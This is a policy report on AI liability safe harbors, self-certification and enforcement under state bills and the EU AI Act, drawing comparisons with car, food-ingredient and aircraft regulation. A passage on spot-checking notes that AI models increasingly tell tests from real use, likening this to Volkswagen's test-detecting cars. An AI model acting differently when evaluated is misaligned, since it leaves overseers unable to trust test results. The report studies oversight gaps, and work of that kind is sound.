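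OpenAI's tone on liability had clearly changed, but it is hard to say how much the company conceded. SB 3444 had conditions and exceptions, so a lawyer could argue that it was not a "blanket" safe harbor either. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, called the sentence "a stance rather than a standard." To turn it into law, Congress would have to decide what standard of care applies, who may sue, and whether following the federal rules is a safe harbor or only evidence of care. Khan also objected that imposing liability after the worst disasters does not undo them.

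In July, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the federal government should aim to prevent harm rather than rely "primarily on accountability afterward." That aim is sensible, but OpenAI's plan would leave every release decision with the developer, so it would still rely heavily on accountability afterward.

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint appeared, Anthropic went further and proposed testing modeled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, according to Khan. In 2024, Anthropic had asked California to remove most enforcement before harm occurs from SB 1047 and rely on liability instead.

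By the fall of 2026, senators of both parties were calling for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, to give them more reason to prevent harm, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

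### Beacon skips a filter

Suppose someone uses Beacon's model to make a pathogen, and 300 people die. Before the release, Beacon could have spent $50 million on a filter that would have halved the chance of a $10 billion disaster. Its managers put that chance at 1 in 1,000, too low to justify the filter's price, so they released the model without it. A careful developer with the same test results would have put the chance at 1 in 50 and the filter's value at $100 million. The attacker's chat logs show that the filter would have stopped him.

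Beacon published accurate test results, listed the safeguards it had, and followed its protocol, in which it never promised a filter. The victims' families sue for negligence.

| Protection | What Beacon must show | What the families must prove about Beacon's conduct | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity (SB 3444) | It published both documents and followed its protocol | Recklessness or intent | Beacon wins |
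| Affirmative defense (SB 813, March 2025) | The model had a valid certificate when the victims were injured | Intentional misconduct | Beacon wins |
| Presumption of care (SB 813, May 2025) | The same certificate | Carelessness, starting with evidence against the presumption | A jury decides |
| Evidence of care (SB 813 as signed) | An auditor performed an audit under an identified standard | Carelessness | A jury decides |
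| None | Nothing | Carelessness | A jury decides |

Under SB 3444, the families' best hope would be an email showing that the managers knew the risk was closer to 1 in 50. But they might have to describe such evidence in their complaint before a court would let them demand Beacon's emails. Proving that the filter was worth twice its price wouldn't help them, because it would show only that Beacon was careless.

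Beacon would have needed a certifier's approval, not just accurate reports, to claim the affirmative defense in SB 813. A demanding certifier would have insisted on the filter, and the attack would have failed. If a lax certifier had approved the model without the filter, the families would have lost their suit even if Beacon's managers had been reckless.

The presumption would have given Beacon a small advantage at the start of the trial. The families would have answered it with the test results and an expert on filters, and the trial would have continued as an ordinary negligence case. Under the law as signed, Beacon could tell the jury about its audit, but an audit of internal controls is weak evidence of whether it needed the filter. Beacon's transparency report could hurt it more than the audit helps, since the report shows that Beacon had the test results and no filter.

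Even without a safe harbor, the families could lose, because they would have to persuade the court that Beacon owed a duty to strangers and that the attacker's crime did not break the chain of causation. None of the four protections changes those parts of the case.

### What the public gets in return

The best argument for a safe harbor is that liability discourages candor. The families used Beacon's accurate report as evidence against the company, and a cautious lawyer would have advised Beacon to publish less. Beacon would have had good reason to be thorough if publishing the report had protected it from suit.

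That argument is persuasive only if the law requires real disclosure. The RISE Act does, because most developers would otherwise keep some of their instructions and training guidance private. SB 3444 called for high-level summaries with generous redactions, mostly from companies that already had to publish them in California. It might have increased disclosure mainly among developers like Beacon while their revenue is below $500 million, since SB 53 does not require them to publish a framework. Illinois could have required those developers to publish one without giving up the families' right to sue.

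Supporters also expect protection to increase spending on safety, because a developer will pay to meet a clear standard if doing so removes an unpredictable risk of lawsuits. The amount it spends then depends on the standard. For a company with Beacon's model but enough money to pay for the whole disaster, the filter reduces expected damages by *q* × $100 million, where *q* is the chance that a court would make the company pay. The filter costs $50 million, so the reduction in damages alone justifies buying it only if *q* is more than one half.

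Immunity brings *q* close to zero for any developer that is not reckless, so the company saves the $50 million unless its protocol or certifier requires the filter. The presumption in SB 813 would have lowered *q* slightly. The same arithmetic also weakens the case against safe harbors. Causation is so hard to prove that *q* may already be below one half. If so, the company has too little reason to buy the filter even without immunity, and a strict certifier could help by requiring it.

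Self-certification lets a developer decide whether to release a model but holds it liable if it decides carelessly. SB 3444 would have removed most of that liability while leaving the decision with the developer. A strong safe harbor is easier to defend when an independent body has judged the safeguards adequate, rather than only checked that the developer followed its own plan. A developer that relied on such a judgment would be partway to pre-release approval, with a private body in place of the state. California does not yet have designated organizations to make these judgments.

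A narrower safe harbor could encourage candor by barring claimants from using a voluntary safety report as evidence, while leaving the developer liable for what it did. In Beacon's case, the families could not have shown the jury the published report, but they could still have demanded the underlying test results and proved that the filter was worth its price. The White House has reportedly considered a related protection for incident reports. In November 2026, a body called the Super Intelligence Force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. If "regulatory liability" covers only fines and other government penalties, victims could still sue.

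## What self-certification has done for cars, food ingredients and aircraft

Carmakers have certified their own vehicles under federal law since the late 1960s. Food companies have decided for themselves since 1958 that some ingredients are safe enough to sell, and Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying its aircraft. Self-certification has the best record in cars, largely because the standards are numerical and the regulator can buy a car and crash-test it.

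### Cars: the maker certifies and the regulator tests samples

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the government writes safety standards and the manufacturer certifies that each vehicle meets them, on a label usually found inside the driver's door. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles beforehand. According to its description of its compliance office, it issues no approval stickers or certificates and has run its own compliance tests since 1968. It generally buys the cars from dealers, as a customer would.

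Many of the tests produce a number. In one, a car hits a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles an hour, and the dummy's head injury score must not exceed 700. The manufacturer doesn't have to run that test and can rely on simulations if that is reasonable. But if NHTSA crashes the car and gets 750, the manufacturer normally has to notify the owners and fix the cars for free, however careful it was. Its care affects only whether it also pays a fine. The remedy similarly doesn't depend on fault under the EU's AI Act, whereas SB 53 doesn't provide for recalls.

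The vehicle safety chapter of the U.S. Code (2023) also requires bankrupt manufacturers to recall and repair defective cars while they reorganize. None of the state AI laws has an equivalent.

The fatality rate on American roads has fallen by 80% over six decades, partly because of federal standards such as those for seat belts and airbags, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*. This supports the standards more than self-certification, since airbags would presumably have saved as many lives if an official had approved each car model. Recalls have worked less well. Owners had only 67% of recalled vehicles repaired from 2010 to 2014, according to NHTSA research cited by the Congressional Research Service (2021).

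The system is also weaker for unfamiliar designs. In a notice on compliance testing, NHTSA (2020) said that its published test procedures govern its own tests, and that a manufacturer may certify a vehicle that those procedures cannot test. For example, a driverless car without a brake pedal cannot be put through a test that begins with someone pressing the pedal. The manufacturer must still meet the standard, but NHTSA loses its easiest way to check compliance.

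### Type approval in Europe

A carmaker in the EU needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a new type of vehicle. An accredited technical service runs or witnesses the tests, and the authority issues the approval. Even under this system, the manufacturer self-certifies that each car it builds matches the approved type.

It is hard to tell which system is safer. The EU has fewer than half as many road deaths per person as the United States, but Americans drive much more, and speeds, roads and drinking habits also differ. *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles* (Flannagan et al., 2015) tried to separate the effect of the cars from that of the roads, using crash data from both regions. Vehicles built to European rules protected people better in front and side crashes, while those built to American rules did better in rollovers. Because the study compared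 two sets of standards, it can't show whether approval before sale makes cars safer.

Pre-sale approval did not stop Volkswagen from cheating on emissions tests. The company programmed its diesel cars to recognize a test and run cleanly until it ended. European authorities and the US Environmental Protection Agency both approved the cars. American emissions rules, unlike the safety rules, require a certificate before sale. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015. The EU has since given the European Commission the power to test cars already on the market and to fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle, adding the kind of after-sale checks on which the American safety system relies.

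### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors (GM) knew before production began in 2002 that the ignition switch for several of its small cars turned too easily, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. A prototype had failed GM's own specification, but the engineer in charge approved it anyway. If the key slipped out of "Run" while someone was driving, the engine could cut out and the front airbags might not inflate in a crash.

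Drivers and journalists began reporting sudden stalls in 2004 and 2005. GM's engineers decided that the stalls were not a safety problem and sent dealers advice for customers. They rejected a change to the head of the key that would have prevented many of the stalls for less than a dollar a car. GM's own investigation later found that in 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch approved a stronger one without changing the part number. This misled colleagues trying to work out why only the older cars were failing.

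By the spring of 2012, GM staff, including some supervisors and lawyers, knew that the ignition switch could disable airbags and that people had died in crashes where this happened. GM had five working days to report a safety defect to NHTSA but took about 20 months. Meanwhile, its dealers kept selling used cars with the switch, along with certificates from GM that the ignition systems and keys met all safety standards.

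In 2014, GM recalled 2.6 million cars over the switch. By September 2015, it had acknowledged 15 deaths. Its compensation fund, which accepted circumstantial evidence, closed that December after approving 124 death claims and 275 injury claims and awarding $594.5 million, Reuters reported.

According to its settlement with NHTSA (2014), GM paid a $35 million civil penalty for reporting the defect late, the maximum for a related series of violations. The U.S. Department of Transportation called it the largest penalty ever paid over a recall. A year later, GM forfeited another $900 million and accepted an independent monitor to avoid prosecution for concealing the defect. Its total costs passed $2 billion. No GM employee went to prison, and the company's US sales rose 5.3% in 2014, according to Michigan Public (2015).

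Changing the keys on 2.6 million cars would have cost less than $2.6 million. GM paid nearly 800 times as much, so the liability was large enough to justify the change. The liability did not influence the engineers because they had classified the ignition switch problem as an annoyance. Once GM knew the switch was dangerous, the prospect of liability may have given some of its staff a reason to keep quiet.

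NHTSA also missed the defect, deciding against an investigation that its staff had proposed in 2007. The certificate on the door did not help, because the government's case concerned a safety defect, not the violation of a federal standard. An ordinary crash test probably would not have revealed the problem either, since it came from a key slipping at the wrong moment. Testing samples is a good way to catch cars that fail an existing test, but it is poorly suited to finding dangers that no test covers.

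### Food: deciding in private that an ingredient is safe

In 1958, Congress required companies to get FDA approval for food additives, but exempted any substance that qualified experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS). Congress was thinking of ingredients like oil, vinegar and flour. *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) explains that the FDA has interpreted the exemption as letting a company decide for itself that even a novel ingredient qualifies and sell it without telling anyone.

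Under the legal standard, competent scientists must be reasonably certain that the substance will do no harm in its intended use. This standard resembles the "reasonable assurance" in SB 1047's June draft, and it sets no numerical threshold for the FDA to check. The company gathers the safety data and usually has a small panel of experts judge them, but it can let one of its own employees decide instead.

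The company may then send the FDA a notice. If the FDA is satisfied, it replies that it has no questions, which is an opinion, not an approval. It can also reply that the company has shown no basis for its conclusion. But a company that gets awkward questions can ask the FDA to stop reviewing the notice, and can still go on selling the ingredient. Of 1,215 completed notices for human and animal food, 231 ended with such a request, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026).

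Nobody knows how many ingredients companies have approved in private. *Erratum* (2013), a correction in the journal Environmental Health Perspectives, reprinted a chart with an estimate of 4,646 GRAS substances in January 2011. The FDA had judged 944 of them safe, and manufacturers had judged about 1,000 safe on their own. An expert panel of the flavor industry's trade association had judged the other 2,702 safe.

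Neltner and colleagues (2013) studied who made the decisions in 451 notices that companies sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made 22% of them, and an employee of a consulting firm it had chosen made 13%. Expert panels selected by the manufacturer's side made the remaining 64%, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013). Practically every decision was therefore made by people the manufacturer employed or helped to choose. At least one of the same ten experts sat on 225 of the 290 panels.

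NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* reported that several food safety experts challenged the study. The study did not show that any of the decisions was wrong, and a small field may have few qualified toxicologists. But it covered companies that were willing to show the FDA their work, and those that kept their decisions private may have been less careful.

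In draft guidance in 2017, the FDA advised companies not to use standing panels or experts with a financial interest. Matouskova and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, looked at 403 notices from 2015 to 2020 and found no sign that any panel had followed the guidance. Seven people held 46% of the panel seats. One consulting firm's managing partner often sat on panels that her own firm had organized. In 30% of cases, the manufacturer's employees made the decision alone, a larger share than in the earlier study.

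Liability is a weak check on these decisions because the harm is hard to trace. Pew Charitable Trusts pointed out that people eat so many ingredients that it is often hard to link an illness to one of them, especially if the illness develops slowly. Sudden illnesses are easier to notice. In 2022, hundreds of people fell ill after eating a frozen lentil dish made with tara flour, which the FDA had not reviewed. Two years later, the FDA concluded that the flour did not qualify as GRAS. But an ingredient that slightly raised the risk of cancer over 20 years might never lead to a lawsuit.

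### The proposal to make companies tell the FDA

On August 10, 2026, the federal health department announced that it wanted to make GRAS notices compulsory. FDA (2026) published the proposed rule the next day and is accepting comments until December 9. Companies would have about 20 months to comply once FDA publishes a final rule. They could send a shorter notice, without the underlying safety data, for ingredients already on the market during the first year after the rule takes effect.

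The rule would end the secrecy, but companies would still certify their own ingredients. They could start selling an ingredient before sending a notice, and FDA officials stressed in October that the exemption from approval would remain (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*). A company could no longer satisfy the FDA by withdrawing its notice, because an abandoned review would count as a failure to notify. The stated consequence is mild, however. The FDA would consider the failure when deciding which ingredients to investigate first.

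The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2026) called the proposal an important step but said it lacked clear enforcement and left a large gap for the thousands of chemicals already in food. The group urged Governor Hochul to sign a New York bill that would make companies disclose the safety evidence for such ingredients.

Courts may strike down the federal rule. Arnall Golden Gregory expects a significant legal challenge in *Self-GRAS No More?*, and Gibson Dunn mentions doubts about whether the FDA has the authority to demand notices without a new law. The agency may also struggle to read all the notices. According to Zimmerman (2026), *RFK Jr’s food policy priorities need more resources to implement*, Heidi Overton, the nominee to lead the FDA, said in September that the agency needed more support to carry out the plan.

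### Aircraft: the maker's employees act for the regulator

Aircraft are only partly self-certified. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve a new design before an airline can fly it, but Congress lets the FAA delegate much of the work. While the 737 MAX was under development, about 1,500 Boeing employees reviewed tests and designs on the government's behalf, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them. Boeing paid the reviewers and managed their careers.

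Delegating work to Boeing lets the FAA rely on engineers who understand the company's aircraft better than almost anyone else. The agency would need many more experts to do all the work itself. Commercial flying also became extraordinarily safe under this arrangement. The FAA normally keeps the riskier or less familiar parts of a project at first and delegates more as work proceeds. For the 737 MAX, the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

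The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing first designed MCAS to work only in unusual high-speed maneuvers. In 2016, it extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. MCAS relied on a single sensor. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the consent of FAA officials who did not know about the 2016 change.

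A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 after a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

A House committee's investigation in 2020 found that delegation had contributed to the 737 MAX crashes in several ways. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but none reported it to the agency. In a 2016 internal survey of employees in this role, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure from the company.

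Delegation was only part of the cause. The two Boeing pilots whom prosecutors held responsible for deceiving the FAA about MCAS did not hold delegated roles. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime unless Boeing fixed the software. The agency had the power to ground the aircraft but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and a second crash killed 157 people.

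### What Boeing paid, and what Congress changed

In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution for conspiring to defraud the FAA. About $1.77 billion of this went to airlines, $500 million went to the victims' families, and only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Boeing also accepted liability for compensatory damages to the families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims, and settled most of the families' lawsuits. Including a 20-month grounding, the crashes probably cost Boeing more than $20 billion. A jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged.

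Boeing's problems continued despite these costs. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. That May, the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to maintain a proper compliance program. The two sides reached another settlement, worth $1.1 billion, in 2025, and a judge reluctantly dismissed the criminal case that November.

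Congress kept delegation but tried to make the delegated employees more independent. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, the FAA must approve each of these employees individually and give them an adviser at the agency. A manager who interferes with their work can face a penalty. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about software that can act without a pilot's command, and the FAA may not delegate certification of a novel safety-critical feature until it has reviewed the assumptions behind it, including how quickly pilots will react. An expert panel required by the act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees but had not eliminated them.

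### Which of the conditions AI models meet

| | Cars | Food ingredients | Aircraft | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable standard | Mostly | No | Mostly | Rarely |
| Samples the regulator can test | Yes | Only if it knows the ingredient exists | Yes, before sale | Yes in the EU, not under SB 53 |
| Recall | Yes, but incomplete | Yes, but not of what people have eaten | Yes, by grounding | Hosted models only |
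| Judges independent of the maker | NHTSA's testers | Rarely | FAA staff, for the work they keep | Few, mostly chosen by the developer |

AI models do worst on measurable standards. They have no equivalent of the 700-point limit on head injury in cars, which NHTSA sets under authority from Congress and any competent laboratory can check. The EU's Code lets each developer choose its own tests and danger thresholds, and SB 53 only requires developers to describe theirs. In this respect, an AI developer's safety determination is closer to a food company's GRAS decision than to a carmaker's certificate. The state AI laws do require large developers to publish some information, a requirement food companies have avoided for GRAS decisions since 1958.

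AI models may be easier to spot-check than cars because every copy of a given version is identical, so one test covers them all until the developer updates the model. But an agency needs the legal power to run that test, which the European Commission has and California's agencies lack under SB 53. Models may also behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did, even if no developer has cheated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so good behavior in a test may be poor evidence of how a model behaves for customers.

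A developer can recall a hosted model more easily than a carmaker can recall a car, because users don't have to visit a dealer, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

Independent judges of AI models are scarce. The internal advisers who agreed with OpenAI that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need extra safeguards had no duty to report to a regulator, unlike the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will bring some independence, but the developer will still hire them. Like the experts on the food panels, auditors who depend on repeat business have a reason to agree with the client even if no single fee depends on the result. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself, or by approving them individually as the FAA now does.

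Car crashes are also frequent enough to expose dangerous defects. They kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, so a defect eventually shows up in complaints, insurance claims and accident reports, though GM's took about a decade to surface. Regulators can't wait for AI catastrophes to produce a similar record, so they will have to learn from near misses, such as the Hugging Face break-in that California did not require OpenAI to report.

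## How the regimes are enforced, compared

A developer that certifies itself carelessly pays a penalty only if somebody finds out and a public official then takes action. None of the five main regimes lets victims sue over a violation. Only SB 1047 would normally have required harm before a penalty.

| Law | Who enforces it | What triggers a penalty | Must harm come first? | Maximum penalty | Can victims sue under it? |
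|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed (vetoed) | California attorney general | Any breach of the developer's duties, including an unreasonably risky release | Yes, or an imminent threat to public safety | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | No |
| SB 53 | California attorney general | Missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements, breaking its own framework | No | $1 million per violation | No |
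| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | New York attorney general | Same as SB 53 | No | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Illinois attorney general | Same as SB 53, plus a missed audit | No | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Intentional or negligent breach, including a poor risk assessment or misleading answers | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |

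Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for a violation that harmed no one, but in most cases it has to report an incident only if the incident caused harm. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators narrowed several kinds of reportable incident late in the drafting to those that hurt someone. New York and Illinois use much the same definition, so the three states usually cannot fine a developer for hiding a loss of control that ended harmlessly.

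The official who can sue may also not receive the incident reports. California developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass the reports on. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, New York's new office is required only to "consider" sending reports to the attorney general. Illinois avoids this problem by requiring developers to report to its emergency agency and its attorney general at the same time, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains.

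### The penalties on one scale

Suppose a company has $50 billion in annual revenue and spent $500 million on computing power to train its latest model.

| Penalty | Maximum | Share of annual revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.006% | About half an hour |
| SB 1047, first violation | $50 million | 0.1% | About 9 hours |
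| SB 1047, later violation | $150 million | 0.3% | About 26 hours |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | About 11 days |

The EU's maximum penalty is 1,500 times California's. Even the $30 million that New York first set for later violations would have equaled little more than five hours of this company's revenue. Governor Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

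A flat fine is a heavier burden for a smaller company. If Beacon, the hypothetical developer, has $600 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.17% of it, or about 15 hours' worth. That share is 83 times as large as the larger company's. SB 1047's penalty for a first violation would have been $12 million for Beacon, or 2% of its revenue.

### What counts as one violation

Suppose the larger company skips a promised test on three models and falsely states in each transparency report that it followed its framework. A court might treat this as a single decision to drop the test, which would limit California to $1 million. Or it might count three broken promises and three false statements, which would raise California's maximum to $6 million. New York and Illinois could each then collect up to $16 million, $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other five.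 If all three laws applied in full and all three states won on every count, the company would owe $38 million, less than seven hours of revenue.

Counting SB 53 violations by the day would change the total far more, but the law has no clause that does this. California's separate AI Transparency Act sets a penalty of only $5,000 but makes each day of noncompliance a new violation, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*. If courts counted SB 53 violations the same way, one promise broken for 90 days could cost a developer $90 million. A developer would argue that legislators deliberately left daily fines out of SB 53, since they wrote them into another law in the same part of the state's code.

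Under older laws, the total penalty can depend heavily on how violations are counted. California's unfair competition law, which Attorney General Bonta is using against OpenAI, caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. Yet in 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, under that law and a related one on false advertising. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation but counted each deceptive communication separately, which produced hundreds of thousands of violations. A misleading safety claim that reached millions of users could in principle bring far larger penalties under these laws than under SB 53.

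### How a false certificate comes to light

Outsiders can compare a company's promises with its published results, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's. They can also test a released model and find that it does something the developer denied. But such a test cannot show whether the developer lied, was careless or made an honest mistake, because that depends on what its staff knew. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

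California and New York also let members of the public report critical safety incidents. Officials have to review the developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

Incident reports from developers are more informative, but they may contain evidence against the developer. Suppose an incident reveals that Beacon skipped a promised test. If Beacon reports the incident, it risks a $1 million penalty for the broken promise and gives victims' lawyers a lead. If it doesn't, it pays nothing unless someone finds out. In that case, California can add another $1 million for the failure to report, while New York or Illinois can add $3 million. These sums give a large company no strong reason to report the incident.

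Auditors can look at the internal record. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and consider the best current audits to reach only the lowest. At that level, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them. They could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Illinois's auditors will therefore be better at catching disorganized companies than deliberately deceptive ones. An audit can also become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes its model, but Illinois requires only one audit a year.

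SB 1047 would have let the state fine auditors who knowingly or recklessly broke its rules, up to $10 million for a series of related violations. The penalty clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* applies only to developers. Illinois requires developers to publish a redacted audit report and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report, so a lax auditor at least risks its reputation.

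Government testing does not rely on the company's own results, and the European Commission can combine it with a demand for internal documents. That combination is the best official tool for telling a mistake from a lie, but it requires staff. An expert quoted by CalMatters (2025) thought SB 53's effectiveness would depend heavily on the resources of the agencies enforcing it. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, but California does not.

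### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

An employee may know that a certificate is false months before an auditor arrives. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the law's whistleblower protections as a way to enforce its transparency rules. These protections matter more in California than elsewhere because the state has no audits or testing as a backup.

SB 1047 would have protected employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers who told the attorney general or the labor commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law.

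The special whistleblower protections in California's *SB 53* cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Suppose a contractor runs Beacon's pathogen tests, and an engineer on another team learns that Beacon ignored the results. The contractor is not covered, and the engineer probably isn't either. The engineer can use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. But releasing a dangerous model does not necessarily violate SB 53, so an employee who reports only the danger might have no protection.

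SB 53 gives the employees it covers fairly strong protection. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can order a temporary remedy that stays in force during an appeal, and can order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

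Critics still expect the law to discourage whistleblowers. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law's qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive, and that it does not provide for compensatory or punitive damages. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, says late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The shortage of clear remedies is a serious problem for someone deciding whether to risk a very well-paid job.

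New York's law has no whistleblower protections of its own, as Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* notes. The gap is smaller than it seems because the state's general whistleblower law is broader than California's.

Illinois copied California's narrow rule but also amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI act. The new clause does not specify whom the employee must tell, while the older clauses next to it list government bodies, courts and supervisors. A court might therefore read the new clause as covering disclosures to a journalist or an outside evaluator.

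The EU applies its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as current employees, but it may do little for people who work in San Francisco under American employment law.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

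The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has good reason to protect security details and trade secrets, and an evaluator cannot do its work if staff are afraid to speak to it. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers broke a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern.

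Even on the researchers' account, the case shows a limit of SB 53. Safety researchers would probably count as covered employees, but the law protects disclosures only to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, and METR is none of these. The researchers would have had more protection if they had raised the same concerns with a manager or the attorney general, provided the concerns involved a violation or a serious public danger. Legislators could close this gap by adding approved outside evaluators to the list and requiring those evaluators to keep legitimate secrets.

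### Enforcement through deception law

The Federal Trade Commission can act against AI companies without an AI statute because it enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect their choices, such as how well a company controls its models.

In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It had begun the inquiry that summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant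 costs and changes to how it designs its models, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The subpoenas do not establish that either company deceived anyone.

The FTC can examine a company's blog posts, advertisements and executive interviews as well as the documents that state laws require. But it normally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, for breaking a privacy order.

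Deception law also gives developers a reason to say less, much as SB 53 gives them a reason to make vague promises. If Beacon claims that its filters block nearly all requests for help with pathogens, that could become evidence against the company once users get around the filters, so its lawyers would probably delete the claim. Losing overconfident claims would do little harm, but the public would also lose specific claims that outsiders could have checked.

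Mandatory disclosure limits this effect, since a large developer cannot comply with SB 53 by publishing nothing about its risk assessments. The FTC's power over unfair practices also limits it, because that power applies whatever the company has claimed. It covers conduct likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. It is less clear whether the power protects a stranger who never used the product but dies in an attack that the product made possible.

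### False statements or unsafe releases

Punishing false statements is easier, because the state doesn't have to decide how safe a model should be. But a company can then be honest about a reckless decision and face no penalty, as under SB 53.

A penalty for unsafe releases addresses the danger itself, but officials have to prove that a risk was unreasonable, even though every competitor may have been taking the same one. A developer that tested carefully could also be punished for bad luck. SB 1047's requirement that harm generally occur before a penalty would have made evidence easier to find, but it would have delayed most penalties until it was too late to prevent the harm.

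The EU's approach is the most sensible of the five because a fine requires intent or negligence, but the power to withdraw a model does not. California could do something similar by adding a fine for careless testing and a power to stop a release.

### A responsible officer or only the company

Of the four American measures, only SB 1047 would have required a senior officer to sign for the company's compliance. The contacts that large developers must name in New York and Illinois only answer official inquiries.

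A fine on a company ultimately falls on its shareholders, who may have known nothing about the decision. An executive who can be punished for signing a false statement has a personal reason to ask for the evidence behind it. American law has required chief executives of public companies to certify their companies' financial reports since 2002, and a willfully false certification can bring up to 20 years in prison. Facebook's 2019 settlement required Mark Zuckerberg to certify the company's privacy compliance every quarter, with personal penalties for a false certification.

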